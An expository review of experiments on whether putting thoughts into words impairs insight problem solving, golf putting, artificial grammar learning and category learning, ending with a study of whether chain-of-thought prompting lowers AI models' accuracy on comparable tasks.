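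Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty ran the broadest test, published in 2010 as *Verbalization and problem solving*. Eighty students attempted 32 problems, half in silence and half thinking aloud. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had not separated insight from spatial thinking. In the 1993 think-aloud experiments, at least two of the three insight problems were partly spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them, while the analytic problems were mostly verbal. They therefore used eight problems of each of four kinds: spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial analytic and verbal analytic. The table leaves out a few problems that almost everyone or almost no one solved.

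| Type of problem | Solved in silence | Solved while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Insight, verbal | 65% | 64% |
| Insight, spatial | 49% | 42% |
| Analytic, verbal | 54% | 61% |
| Analytic, spatial | 41% | 35% |

Thinking aloud affected spatial problems differently from verbal ones, but there was no such difference between insight and analytic problems. By the solution rates listed in the paper, people thinking aloud did worse on 12 of the 16 spatial problems and only 3 of the 16 verbal ones, although the paper gives the spatial count as 14. Thinking aloud lowered these students' scores on Raven's Matrices, one of the spatial tasks, from 54 to 41 percent, whereas Fox and Charness had found that it helped older adults on the same test.

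Gilhooly and colleagues conclude that the 1993 results came largely from using spatial puzzles as insight problems. Thinking aloud did lower scores on spatial problems in their study, as this explanation predicts, but only by 6 or 7 points, which can't account for a loss of 35. The two insight problems it significantly impaired, the socks and a puzzle about lilies that double every day, were both verbal. With 32 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

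The instructions might explain more of the conflict. The 1993 instructions told students to say aloud "anything you read, questions you ask yourself and so forth". Gilhooly and colleagues think this may have prompted them to reread the problem, which would strengthen their first, misleading interpretation of it. For example, rereading "in a ratio of four to five" would probably keep them thinking about ratios. This explanation has the advantage of predicting harm only on insight problems, because on an analytic problem the first interpretation is the right one.

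Fleck and Weisberg also criticised the 1993 study for giving students only one practice problem, an analytic one. Without more training, the students may have slipped into explaining and justifying their ideas. Gilhooly and colleagues gave four practice problems, two of which needed insight, and told people to speak as if they were alone in the room. The procedures were otherwise similar. Both teams asked people not to plan what they said and reminded them to talk after 15 seconds of silence. Gilhooly and colleagues also list a reminder to "explain what you are thinking and why", but don't say who received it. If some of the people thinking aloud received it, their instructions were closer to those of 1993 than the researchers intended.

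The instructions could explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do, because the later studies changed the instructions, the practice and most of the problems at once. To test this, researchers would need to give the two sets of instructions to different groups working on the same problems. One comparison is already possible because both sets of experiments included the triangle of coins. In the later study, 65 percent solved it in silence and 58 percent while thinking aloud, a small difference that could easily be chance.

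Thinking aloud probably doesn't do much harm to insight in general. For the spatial insight problems in Gilhooly and colleagues' study, the 95 percent interval runs from about 19 points worse to 5 points better, which excludes a loss as large as 35 points. A delay is more plausible. In a later experiment, people who thought aloud were behind on insight problems until past the middle of the allotted time, but not at the end. People solved more problems when the experimenters occupied their inner speech by playing irrelevant speech or having them repeat something aloud. If that result holds up, inner speech may interfere with insight even when people work in silence, and thinking aloud would then add little interference.

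### Talking about a putt

In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested whether describing their putting makes golfers putt worse afterwards. They asked 80 golfers to putt from 1.83 metres until they holed three in a row. For the next five minutes, the golfers either described everything they could remember about their putting or did an unrelated verbal task. Then they had to hole three in a row again. Among the more skilled half, golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts as those who hadn't. Among the less skilled half, describing it made no significant difference.

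Needing twice as many attempts doesn't mean being half as accurate, because runs of successes are very sensitive to accuracy. If a golfer holes each putt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of attempts she needs for three in a row is

(1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*) *p*³).

This gives 6.4 attempts for someone who holes 70 percent of her putts and 12.7 for someone who holes 52 percent. That drop would still matter a great deal to a golfer. But the number of attempts also varies widely by chance, so with about 20 people in each group the estimate is rough.

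In the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, Flegal attributes the result to a mismatch between memories that people can put into words and the non-verbal memories that skills depend on. This is Melcher and Schooler's hypothesis applied to movement. On this account, the better golfers could do more than they could describe, while the weaker golfers had less skill to disrupt. None of these golfers was a professional, however. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson suggests that professionals might be less vulnerable if they have often practised talking about their skill. That would match the results for wine experts, but the study didn't test it.

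If the harm comes from disturbing a skill that people can't put into words, beginners who learned without much conscious thought should also perform worse after trying to describe it. Researchers in France tested this with 80 adults who had never played golf. Half started close to the hole and moved back, so they rarely missed and had little reason to wonder what they were doing wrong. The others started far away and moved closer, and they missed about half their putts, which encouraged them to try out ideas about how to putt. After 160 practice putts, some people in each group described their putting for three minutes while the others did word puzzles. Then everyone took 40 putts from a distance between those the two groups had practised.

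Describing did more harm to the people who had missed a lot, the opposite of what was predicted. In that group, those who did word puzzles holed about six more putts out of 40 than in their last round of practice, from a shorter distance, while those who described their putting holed only two or three more. Among the people who had rarely missed, describing made no clear difference. A separate analysis that predicted each person's score from her practice found only marginal harm from describing overall, and no reliable difference between the ways of learning. So describing didn't help beginners, contrary to what many sports teachers assume, and it may have hurt them a little. The experiment doesn't support the idea that the least verbal skills are the most vulnerable.

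### Attending to a movement while making it

The golfers in these experiments described their putting before they putted again. Most research on overthinking in sport instead concerns what people attend to during the movement. A golfer can concentrate on her wrists without putting anything into words, or describe her stroke and then stop thinking about it.

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr showed that skilled golfers usually attend little to their putting. Their experienced golfers could say more than novices about how to putt in general, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. With a strangely shaped and weighted putter, they remembered more, presumably because they had to attend to what they were doing. Beilock and Carr also found that people who practised putting in front of a video camera held up better under pressure than people who practised normally. The camera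 had presumably got them used to being self-conscious. A year later, they and two colleagues found that experienced golfers putted less accurately while monitoring their swing than while listening for a tone.

Later studies have generally found that attending to the parts of a movement hurts experts' performance and either helps novices or makes no difference to them. Novices have to control their movements step by step anyway, whereas experts who do so disrupt a movement that runs well without conscious control. This pattern resembles what Flegal and Anderson found, but it can be explained without any effect of putting the movement into words.

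Describing a putting stroke might harm a golfer's next one by drawing her attention to its parts. Flegal and Anderson consider both this explanation and the possibility that describing a skill disrupts the memory it depends on. Researchers could test between the two by having golfers listen for a tone after they have described their putting. The tone should restore their accuracy if the problem is misplaced attention, because it would occupy that attention, but it shouldn't help if describing has disrupted the memory.

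Conscious control doesn't always make experts worse, either. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran asked expert golfers to adjust their putting technique. This changed the timing of their stroke, but they holed as many putts as before. Experts may therefore be able to change how they move without losing accuracy, at least on putts in an experiment.

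*Cognitive Mediation of Putting* reports what golfers said when they thought aloud while putting. More skilled and less skilled players mentioned the mechanics of the movement about equally often, and both groups reported more thoughts on harder putts. The researchers conclude that skilled players rely on planning and analysis more than accounts of expertise as automatic suggest. Golfers read the slope of a green consciously, for example, even if they don't consciously control the stroke. Talking through a plan for a putt is therefore different from describing how the arms moved, and the evidence of harm concerns only descriptions of the movement.

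### How well the findings replicate

Only the face effect has been replicated in a large independent study. For wine, the evidence of harm comes from 43 regular drinkers, and Hughson and Boakes did not confirm it. If the true effect were half as large as the one Melcher and Schooler found, a new study would need about 100 regular drinkers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

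The experiments on jam, courses and posters gave consistent results, and the course study was fairly large. But Timothy Wilson helped to run all three, so other researchers should repeat them, preferably with later satisfaction as the standard. On insight problems, Schooler and his colleagues found harm in four experiments, but others using more careful think-aloud instructions and more problems have found little or none. A modest impairment on spatial problems is more credible, although even that is hard to reconcile with the 2011 meta-analysis, which found no detectable effect of thinking aloud, whether or not the task was mainly visual.

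Researchers have repeatedly found that attending to the parts of a practised movement can hurt skilled players' performance. The evidence that describing the movement beforehand also hurts it comes mainly from the 40 better golfers in Flegal and Anderson's study. The University of Michigan mentions similar findings from Italian research on gymnastics that was then still under way. The French experiment with beginners also showed some harm, but in the group where harm was least likely according to the theory.

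## Whether searching for rules hurts implicit learning

The French researchers arranged golf practice so that beginners rarely missed, in an attempt to give them a skill they couldn't put into words. An artificial grammar is better suited to this because the experimenter knows every rule and can compare the rules with what learners say and how they sort new strings. Arthur Reber, the psychologist who introduced the method in 1967, later found that people learned a grammar less well when he told them to look for its rules. Other experiments, with simpler or more visible rules, have found the opposite. Psychologists also disagree about whether the learners know anything they can't report. If they don't, looking for rules can't hurt learning by disturbing wordless knowledge.

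### How people learn an artificial grammar

Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artifical Grammar Tasks*, used a grammar that Reber and Lewis had published in 1977. It has four points between the entrance and the exit:

| At | Letters allowed next |
|---|---|
| Entrance | T (go to point 1) or P (go to point 2) |
| Point 1 | S (stay at point 1) or X (go to point 3) |
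| Point 2 | T (stay at point 2) or V (go to point 4) |
| Point 3 | X (go to point 2) or S (exit) |
| Point 4 | P (go to point 3) or V (exit) |

The string TSXS is legal because T leads from the entrance to point 1, S loops back to point 1, X leads to point 3 and S leads to the exit. PTVPS and TXXVV are also legal. Changing the first S to a P gives TPXS, which is illegal because no arrow marked P leaves point 1. Only 43 of the 488,250 possible strings of three to eight letters made from T, P, S, X and V are legal.

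The rules are hard to state because what can follow a letter depends on where that letter appears in the string. After a T at the start of a string, the next letter must be S or X, but after any later T, it must be T or V.

In a typical experiment, people memorise strings of letters that follow certain rules, for what they think is a study of memory. The experimenter then tells them that there are rules, but not what they are, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow them. People usually get about 65 percent right, when guessing would give 50 percent, but they generally can't describe the rules well enough to account for their scores.

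However, 50 percent isn't always the right baseline. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reviews experiments in which some people took the test without any training. In an earlier list of five experiments, most of the untrained groups scored 50 percent, but in two they did better, and one unpublished study found a score as high as 60 percent. Untrained people may learn something during the test, because the legal strings resemble one another. A score in the mid-50s may therefore reflect little or no learning from the training strings.

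### Telling learners to look for the rules

In 1976, Reber asked two groups to memorise strings and told one of them to look for rules as well. Afterwards, he told everyone about the grammar and had them judge new strings. The people who had only memorised were right more often. According to Fallshore and Schooler, people who look for rules in experiments of this kind have often also taken longer to memorise the strings.

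Reber concluded that people learn complex rules best without trying to find them. But participants got the instruction to look for rules before they saw any strings, so the search may have taken attention away from memorising. Someone testing whether every string ends in S isn't paying much attention to the letters in the middle.

Van den Bos and Poletiek (2008), in *Effects of Grammar Complexity on Artificial Grammar Learning*, compared instructions to memorise with instructions to look for rules across ten grammars. Sixty students at Leiden University each learned one grammar, with three students per grammar under each instruction. They saw 60 strings for five seconds each. After each string, memorisers had to type all of it, while those looking for rules typed whichever part they thought was important. Both groups then saw the string again for two seconds to check their answer. In the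 test, they judged 50 new strings, some of which the researchers had made illegal by swapping two neighbouring letters.

A swap can create a pair of letters that the grammar never produces, such as TP in the grammar above. It can also create a triple that the grammar never produces, even though both pairs within it are legal.

| Test strings | Correct after memorising | Correct after looking for rules |
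|---|---|---|
| All strings | 61% | 56% |
| Legal | 67% | 59% |
| Illegal: three impossible pairs | 67% | 61% |
| Illegal: two impossible pairs and an impossible triple | 49% | 51% |
| Illegal: two or more impossible triples | 52% | 41% |

Memorising improved judgements overall by 5.7 percentage points (95 percent interval roughly 2 to 9 points). Both groups were good at rejecting strings with three impossible pairs, but neither did reliably better than guessing on the other illegal strings. So even the memorisers seem to have learned mostly which letters can stand next to each other.

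The aim of finding rules may not have caused the difference. People who have to reproduce whole strings practise every letter, whereas people who type only an important part can neglect the rest. A fairer comparison would have everyone type the whole string and tell only some of them to look for rules.

Van den Bos and Poletiek found that memorisers did worse as the grammars became more complex, while the scores of people looking for rules did not change detectably. With the most complex grammar, memorising was no better than looking for rules. If Reber was right that implicit learning copes especially well with complicated material, memorising should have had its biggest advantage there. In *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* (2015), the same researchers again found that people learned a simple grammar better than a complex one.

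Topological entropy, a measure of how quickly the number of legal strings grows as they get longer, best predicted the memorisers' scores in 2008. It tends to be high when a learner has to remember several earlier letters to know which one can come next. In 2019, the journal corrected an error in how the researchers had computed it. A higher number of different letter pairs in the grammar, a simpler measure of complexity, also predicted lower scores, but only narrowly reached significance (*p* = 0.041). The comparison between memorising and looking for rules doesn't depend on either measure.

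### When looking for rules helps

Four years after his original finding, Reber showed with Kassin, Lewis and Cantor that the effect of searching for rules depends on how easily people can see the structure. According to *A critical reappraisal of the evidence for unconscious abstraction of deterministic rules*, people told to search for rules classified strings better than those who were not when the grammar was salient and easy to discover. When the structure was very hard to discover, both groups did better than chance, but people who had not looked for rules did better.

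It's easy to see how this could happen with the grammar above. Suppose a learner sees this list:

- TXS
- TSXS
- TSSXS
- TSSSXS

If a learner looking for rules sees strings with different numbers of S's between the T and the X grouped together, she will soon notice that any number of S's can go there. If the same strings are scattered among others such as PVPXTVPS, she may try several wrong rules and never notice this one. The grammar is the same in both cases, so its complexity alone doesn't determine whether searching for rules will help.

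The type of rule matters too. In 1989, Mathews and colleagues found that people learned a biconditional grammar, in which the letter in one position determines the letter in another, better by looking for rules than by memorising. Johnstone and Shanks later found the same. These grammars have only four rules, compared with at least 20 in the Leiden experiment. Memorising neighbouring letters also helps less when the letters that depend on each other are far apart.

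Together, these results suggest that telling people to search for a rule helps those who can find it, or a useful part of it, and hurts those who can't. They provide little evidence about the effect of putting knowledge into words, since learners can search silently.

### What learners know about the grammar

Reber's explanation is that people have two learning systems. One learns deliberately and produces knowledge that people can report. The other learns the structure of the material unintentionally, and people have little access to what it has learned. In Hayes and Broadbent's 1988 version, the deliberate system relies on working memory, so it can handle only a few features at a time. The implicit system stores how often all the elements occur together, without selecting among them. On this account, people who deliberately look for the rules of a complicated grammar rely on the system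 that is worse at learning it.

On a one-system account, learners know fragments of the strings and could report at least some of them if asked in the right way. They can't state the grammar because they never learned it. Telling them to search for rules hurts learning when it leads them to pursue wrong hypotheses instead of learning more fragments.

A learner could do well on Fallshore and Schooler's test by knowing only fragments of the grammar, even if she couldn't state the grammar when asked. The test contained 22 legal strings and 22 illegal ones. Suppose she notices only that, except at the start of a string, P always comes after V. If she rejects only the strings that break this rule, she will correctly reject ten illegal strings and accept all the legal ones. She will get 32 out of 44 right, or 73 percent, which is better than most people do in such experiments. If she knew all 16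 legal pairs of letters, which all occur in the 15 training strings, she would get 38 right, or 86 percent. She would wrongly accept only illegal strings such as PTXVV, in which every pair is legal.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, asked learners for this kind of partial knowledge. Fifty students studied strings from a grammar, either one at a time or all at once, with or without an instruction to search for rules. Another 15 students served as controls. In the test, everyone judged whether strings were legal and reported the basis for their judgements. The reported rules accounted for the students' judgements, with no significant remainder that would have required unconscious knowledge. Each student had their own set of rules. Many were only partly right, and each applied to only some of the strings, but together they separated legal strings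 from illegal ones better than chance.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested the same idea in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*. According to the abstract, some people studied legal strings as usual, while others studied only a list of the letter pairs that made up those strings. The two groups' judgements of new strings did not differ. People who had seen only pairs had little chance to absorb the whole grammar, so it seems that people can do the usual test without knowing it.

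Defenders of the two-system account can reasonably reply that someone who feels that a string is wrong, and then has to say why, can look for an odd-looking part and name it. Her report would match her judgement even if the reason came to her afterwards, just as the problem-solver in an earlier example could say yes when asked about subgoals. In a related dispute with Reber, Allen and Regan about method, Dulany and his colleagues insisted in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* (1985) that people should be assessed at the moment of judgement, not by what they can recall later. This avoids relying on memory for rules they may have forgotten, but people can still invent a reason on the spot.

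Confidence ratings also suggest that learners know more than they realise. In the Leiden experiment, people rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. When memorisers gave a rating of 1 or 2, they were right 63 percent of the time, clearly above chance (50 percent). People who had looked for rules were right 55 percent of the time at these ratings, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. But someone with low confidence may still be aware of what she knows. She might remember seeing VP several times but doubt that it matters.

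The dispute also mixes the question of whether people learn rules or fragments with the question of whether they can report what they learn. Knowlton and Squire (1996) treat these separately. They conclude that people learn both abstract information about the strings and how common particular fragments are, and that neither kind of learning depends on declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that people can consciously recall. If so, the one-system account could be right that people rely on fragments but wrong that they know about them consciously.

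Evidence for the abstract knowledge comes from tests that change the letters. People who have learned strings of T, P, S, X and V can sometimes recognise strings that follow the same grammar but use other letters. They can't do this by remembering that P follows V. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, accept that such transfer may involve abstract knowledge but doubt that the knowledge is implicit. A learner might deliberately work out that the new M behaves like the old S. The knowledge may not even be abstract, because a simple model that stores only pairs and triples of letters from the training strings can outperform people on this kind of test.

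The fragment explanation seems more convincing for the ordinary test because it accounts for why people score only about 65 percent and miss impossible triples. It is much less clear whether all the knowledge of fragments is conscious.

### Stating the rules after learning

In Reber's 1976 experiment, people searched for rules while they were learning, so the search could have made them learn less. Fallshore and Schooler had people put rules into words only after the learning was over, to find out whether doing so also affects what people have already learned.

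Twenty-seven psychology students at the University of Pittsburgh memorised 15 strings in sets of three, without being told anything about rules. They saw each string for five seconds, then wrote down all three from memory. They moved on to the next set when they got the whole set right twice in a row, or after about seven attempts. The researchers dropped six students because they did not learn four or more of the five sets in the allotted attempts, which left 21.

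For the next four minutes, ten of them wrote down the rules they had learned while memorising. The other 11 wrote down the rules of a sport of their choice. The researchers then told the second group that the letter strings had followed rules as well. Everyone then sorted 88 cards, which showed each of the 44 test strings twice.

The students who had described a sport sorted 56.1 cards correctly on average, or 64 percent, which is typical for this task. Those who had written rules for the strings sorted 47.7 correctly, or 54 percent. Some untrained groups do as well, so writing the rules may have almost completely prevented the students from using what they had learned.

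The experiment is very small, though, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1 card to about 15. Fallshore and Schooler report a *p*-value below 0.01, but the test statistic they give (*t* = 2.509 with 19 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02. They themselves call the evidence preliminary.

If the result is right, the harm can't come from learning less, because both groups had finished learning before anyone mentioned rules. Fallshore and Schooler conclude that verbalizing disrupts access to implicit knowledge, as they think it does for faces. But the one-system account can explain the result too. The students had memorised the strings without looking for rules, and then had four minutes to write down rules they might not have known. They probably wrote down some bad guesses and used them to sort the cards. A student who had written that P comes only at the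 start or after V should have done well, so not many students can have found and relied on that rule.

Besides writing something different, the control group had little time to form theories about the rules, because its members first heard about them just before sorting. Adding a group that thought about the rules for four minutes without writing or speaking would show whether putting thoughts into words mattered.

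### Results that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that looking for rules will help with simple grammars and hurt with complicated ones, so repeating that comparison won't settle much. They make different predictions about some other experiments:

| Experiment | If a search disturbs a separate implicit system | If a search leads to wrong hypotheses about fragments |
|---|---|---|
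| Tell people to look for letters that often occur together | They still do worse than memorisers on a complicated grammar | The harm shrinks or disappears |
| Compare each person's errors with the rules she wrote | People do worse even if what they wrote was correct | People do worse mainly on strings that their wrong rules misclassify |
| Test illegal strings made only of familiar fragments | Memorisers can still reject many of them | Memorisers accept most of them |

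The last of these tests depends on what the implicit system learns. If it stores only fragments, as in some versions of the two-system account, it can't reject such strings either. The Leiden results come from a similar test and suggest that it does store fragments, since memorisers couldn't reliably reject strings with impossible triples. The other two experiments test more directly why searching does harm.

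Fallshore and Schooler could have used the rules their students wrote to make the comparison in the second row, but with only ten students they would have learned little. A larger study could also give some people correct rules to copy out and others incorrect ones. If copying correct rules impaired sorting, wrong hypotheses couldn't explain the impairment.

Measuring awareness in more than one way would also help, because any single measure can miss knowledge that a person has but doesn't trust or doesn't think to mention. The one-system account will be hard to defend if people classify strings correctly even when they report no basis for the judgement, give it the lowest confidence and fail to recognise the relevant letter pair.

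### Explaining when a rule has exceptions

Searching for rules can also hurt learning that isn't implicit. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), 240 people had to learn whether ten imaginary vehicles were "Daxes" or "Kezes". On each trial, a person read a description of a vehicle, guessed its category, was told the answer and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds. During those seconds, some people had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, and others had to say whatever they were thinking. They repeated all ten vehicles until they classified every one correctly, for up to 15 rounds.

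Each vehicle had its own colour, which never changed. It also had a clue about climate, and three features that were no help, such as the number of doors. For half of the participants, every Dax had a clue that suggested a cold climate and every Kez one that suggested a warm climate. For the others, the researchers swapped the clues of one Dax and one Kez in each round, so two vehicles broke the pattern. One such round might look like this:

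| Colour | Climate clue | Category | Rule: "cold-climate vehicles are Daxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Drives on glaciers | Dax | Right |
| Silver | Made in Norway | Dax | Right |
| Purple | Used in mountain climbing | Dax | Right |
| Red | Lightly insulated | Dax | Wrong |
| Yellow | Has treads | Dax | Right |
| Cyan | Drives in jungles | Kez | Right |
| Magenta | Made in Africa | Kez | Right |
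| Olive | Has wheels | Kez | Right |
| Maroon | Heavily insulated | Kez | Wrong |
| Lime | Used on safaris | Kez | Right |

Someone who follows the climate rule gets eight out of ten right in every round. She might add to the rule that insulation works the other way round. But if the researchers swap the glacier and jungle clues in the next round and put the insulation clues back, she will get four wrong instead of two. Someone who memorises that the red one is a Dax, the maroon one is a Kez, and so on for all ten colours will get everything right. Memorising is harder at first, because there are ten facts to learn instead of one.

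When some vehicles were exceptions to the pattern, the people who explained took 0.38 standard deviations longer to learn the vehicles than those who thought aloud. Fifty-two percent of the people who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. When every vehicle fitted the pattern, the people who explained were slightly faster, though this difference could be due to chance.

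In later tests, the people who had explained knew more about the climate clues and less about the colours than those who had not. When the researchers paired the colour of a Dax with the climate clue of a Kez, or the reverse, the people who had explained were more likely to go by the climate clue. They also mentioned the colours less often when describing how the categories differed.

Williams and colleagues attribute this to people expecting an explanation to cover more than one case. "It's a Dax because it's red" is true of one vehicle but seems to explain nothing, whereas "it's a Dax because it's built for the cold" connects that vehicle with others. People who have to explain therefore look for a broad pattern and may stick with it after seeing exceptions. The same search for patterns probably helps students who explain a lesson to themselves.

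Because both groups talked, talking alone can't explain the difference. But a computer error destroyed almost all the recordings, so the researchers couldn't check how many of the people thinking aloud also explained things. If many did, the effect of explaining is probably larger than the measured difference.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals, each with a name and a photograph, often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted who gave. Some participants explained each person's behaviour as they studied it, while the others knew only that they would have to explain it later, so both groups expected that there was something to explain. When the patterns had exceptions, participants who explained during learning made about half a standard deviation more errors than the others. The extra errors were mainly on the exceptions and persisted into the fifth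 and last round. When the patterns had no exceptions, explaining made no detectable difference.

These experiments support part of the one-system account of letter strings, because they show that looking for a general pattern can hurt learning without disturbing any implicit system. Everyone knew they had to learn categories and found out the right answer after each guess, but a person who keeps testing ideas about climate has less time to consider colours. The same may happen when people search a complicated grammar for rules, but the experiments can't show that it does, because most people could easily state the rule for the vehicles.

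The vehicle experiment's measure of success also favoured memorising, because the same ten vehicles came back in every round. If an eleventh had appeared in a new colour, someone who knew only the colours would have had to guess, while someone using the climate rule would probably still have been right about eight times in ten. Needham and Begg found such a trade-off in 1991. People who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems were better at solving similar new problems than people who tried to memorise the solutions, but they remembered the original examples less well.

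## Whether chain-of-thought hurts models on tasks where verbal thinking hurts people

Tania Lombrozo, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment with the imaginary vehicles, later worked with Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and others to test AI models on much the same task. They picked six kinds of task on which verbal thinking had made people do worse, and tested whether chain-of-thought made models do worse too.

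Liu and colleagues think people and models may share some limits. Language describes small differences between faces poorly, whoever uses it, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up the human habit of explaining things by broad patterns. They offer the results of psychology experiments as a rule of thumb to help developers predict where chain-of-thought might fail, but they don't claim that models work the way people do.

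The opposing view is that models lose accuracy for different reasons than people do, so the tasks where verbal thinking hurts people reveal little about where chain-of-thought will hurt models. Models do make some mistakes that people don't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that 30 is more common in the text it learned from.

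If chain-of-thought hurts models because they share people's limits, it should hurt most on tasks that are hard to put into words or whose patterns have exceptions, and models' failures should match people's in detail. If the causes are specific to models, chain-of-thought should also hurt performance on tasks with rules that are easy to state.

### Letter strings

Liu and colleagues generated 100 artificial grammars structured roughly like the one Fallshore and Schooler used. For each grammar, they gave a model 15 legal strings and had it classify 44 new ones, each in a separate question. Half of the new strings were legal, and the rest had one letter changed. They instructed the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" in the direct-answering condition and to reason before answering in the chain-of-thought condition.

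The table gives the results for these strings and for the face task described below. Guessing would score 50 percent on strings and 20 percent on faces.

| Model | Strings, direct → chain-of-thought | Faces, direct → chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
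| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% → 57.1% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% → 58.3% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% → 57.9% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% → 51.5% | – |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | – | 15.8% → 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | – | 9.2% → 6.0% |

With chain-of-thought, seven of the eight models did worse on strings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. The median loss was about 4 points, so GPT-4o's loss of 23 is much larger than typical. Every model scored between 51 and 68 percent with chain-of-thought, so those that had done well answering directly generally lost the most.

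The study's best-known figure, a loss of 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. On a subset of 440 questions, o1-preview scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o, used as a stand-in for o1-preview without reasoning, scored 94.0 percent when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o scored 62.5 percent on the same subset, a loss of 31.5 points within a single model. The best-known figure therefore only slightly exaggerates a real effect, at least for GPT-4o.

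GPT-4o's loss in accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers made the model's output more random. With simpler grammars, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy from 89 to 77 percent for one size and from 84 to 67 percent for the next size down. It did no harm only on the simplest grammars, where GPT-4o got everything right with or without it.

It's less clear that the loss has the same cause as in people. Liu and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's failures, in which it had to judge whether the string DGBDQC was legal. The model wrote that all the example strings have seven letters, noted that this one has six, and rejected it. But only six of the 15 examples have seven letters, and the string is legal. Every pair of neighbouring letters in it also occurs in the examples, so checking the pairs would have given the right answer.

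A person could also settle on a wrong rule, but probably not one that a glance at the list disproves. Models are prone to this kind of mistake because they process text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters. For example, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Gemma4-31B, counted 11 letters in "undeclared" instead of 10. The model processes the word as three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared".

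Another result suggests that GPT-4o had trouble carrying out its analysis. Liu and colleagues told it to identify and use common letter pairs, which should help people if their trouble is that they pursue the wrong rules. GPT-4o then scored 68.4 percent on the subset of 440 questions, about 6 points better than with ordinary chain-of-thought but far below the 94 percent it got by answering directly. A model that miscounts letters may also make mistakes when it lists pairs, even if it is looking for the right thing, though one could instead compare this result to a search disturbing a separate implicit system in people.

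### Faces

For the face task, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. In each one, a model was given a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All five people fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so those traits alone couldn't identify the right picture. To prompt chain-of-thought, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question.

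All six vision-language models did worse with chain-of-thought, although for one the difference could easily be due to chance. The two InternVL2 models did worse than guessing even without chain-of-thought. Liu and colleagues say that weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

The model's task was quite different from the witness's, though the result resembles verbal overshadowing. The model was given the first picture together with the other five, so it didn't have to remember a face. The right person was always in the set and the model had to choose someone, so greater caution about choosing anyone, which explains part of the human effect, can't explain the models' drop in accuracy.

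Results from an easier version of the task fit the idea of a shared limit even less well. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the five people did not share a description. A few words such as "old man with red hair" could be enough to identify the right one, so chain-of-thought should have hurt less if the trouble came from a shortage of words for faces. Instead, it lowered accuracy from 61 percent to 32 percent. With so few problems, the size of the loss is uncertain, but it clearly didn't go away. In people, Kitagami found overshadowing only when the other faces resembled the target.

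Liu and colleagues also tested whether chain-of-thought hurt GPT-4o only because the model mixed up the pictures. They showed it just two pictures and asked whether both were of the same person. Chain-of-thought still lowered accuracy, from 72 to 62 percent. Confusion over the order of the pictures is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result doesn't show whether the model described the faces wrongly or stopped using the pictures after describing them.

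### Categories with exceptions

In the vehicle task, a model sorted ten vehicles into Class A and Class B, with feedback after each answer, and went through the list up to 15 times. A climate clue gave the right answer for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, which replaced the colours in the original experiment. The earlier questions, answers and feedback stayed in the conversation, so from the second pass onwards a model could look up each plate and get everything right. Without lucky guesses, a model therefore can't do much better than two passes.

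| Model | Average passes, direct | Average passes, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

GPT-4o with chain-of-thought levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score someone would get by following the climate rule. This is the study's best evidence that a model can fail the same way people do. Chain-of-thought also helped GPT-4o in the way that explaining helps people. On the first pass, when every vehicle was new and there was no plate to look up, GPT-4o did better with chain-of-thought than without it.

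In the two experiments, people explained a vehicle's category after learning the right answer, whereas the models reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues regard these as roughly equivalent, because a model can reason about earlier feedback while it prepares its next answer. But a person who explains a known answer is trying to learn, and explaining may lead them to remember the wrong things. The models had all the right answers available, but their reasoning led them to use something else.

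The category names may have added to the problem. In one wrong answer that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o writes that Class A vehicles are typically "designed for heavy commercial use" and tries to work out whether a jungle vehicle qualifies. People who had to tell Daxes from Kezes had no such associations to mislead them.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the licence plate with a plate type, 0 or 1, that matched the category every time. GPT-4o needed 1.8 passes on average to complete the list when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought, it failed to do so within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. A habit of looking for broad patterns should have helped, since plate type gives a simple rule. GPT-4o seems to have relied on a clue that sounded relevant instead of the plate type. People might do the same, but the vehicles in the original experiment had no feature like this.

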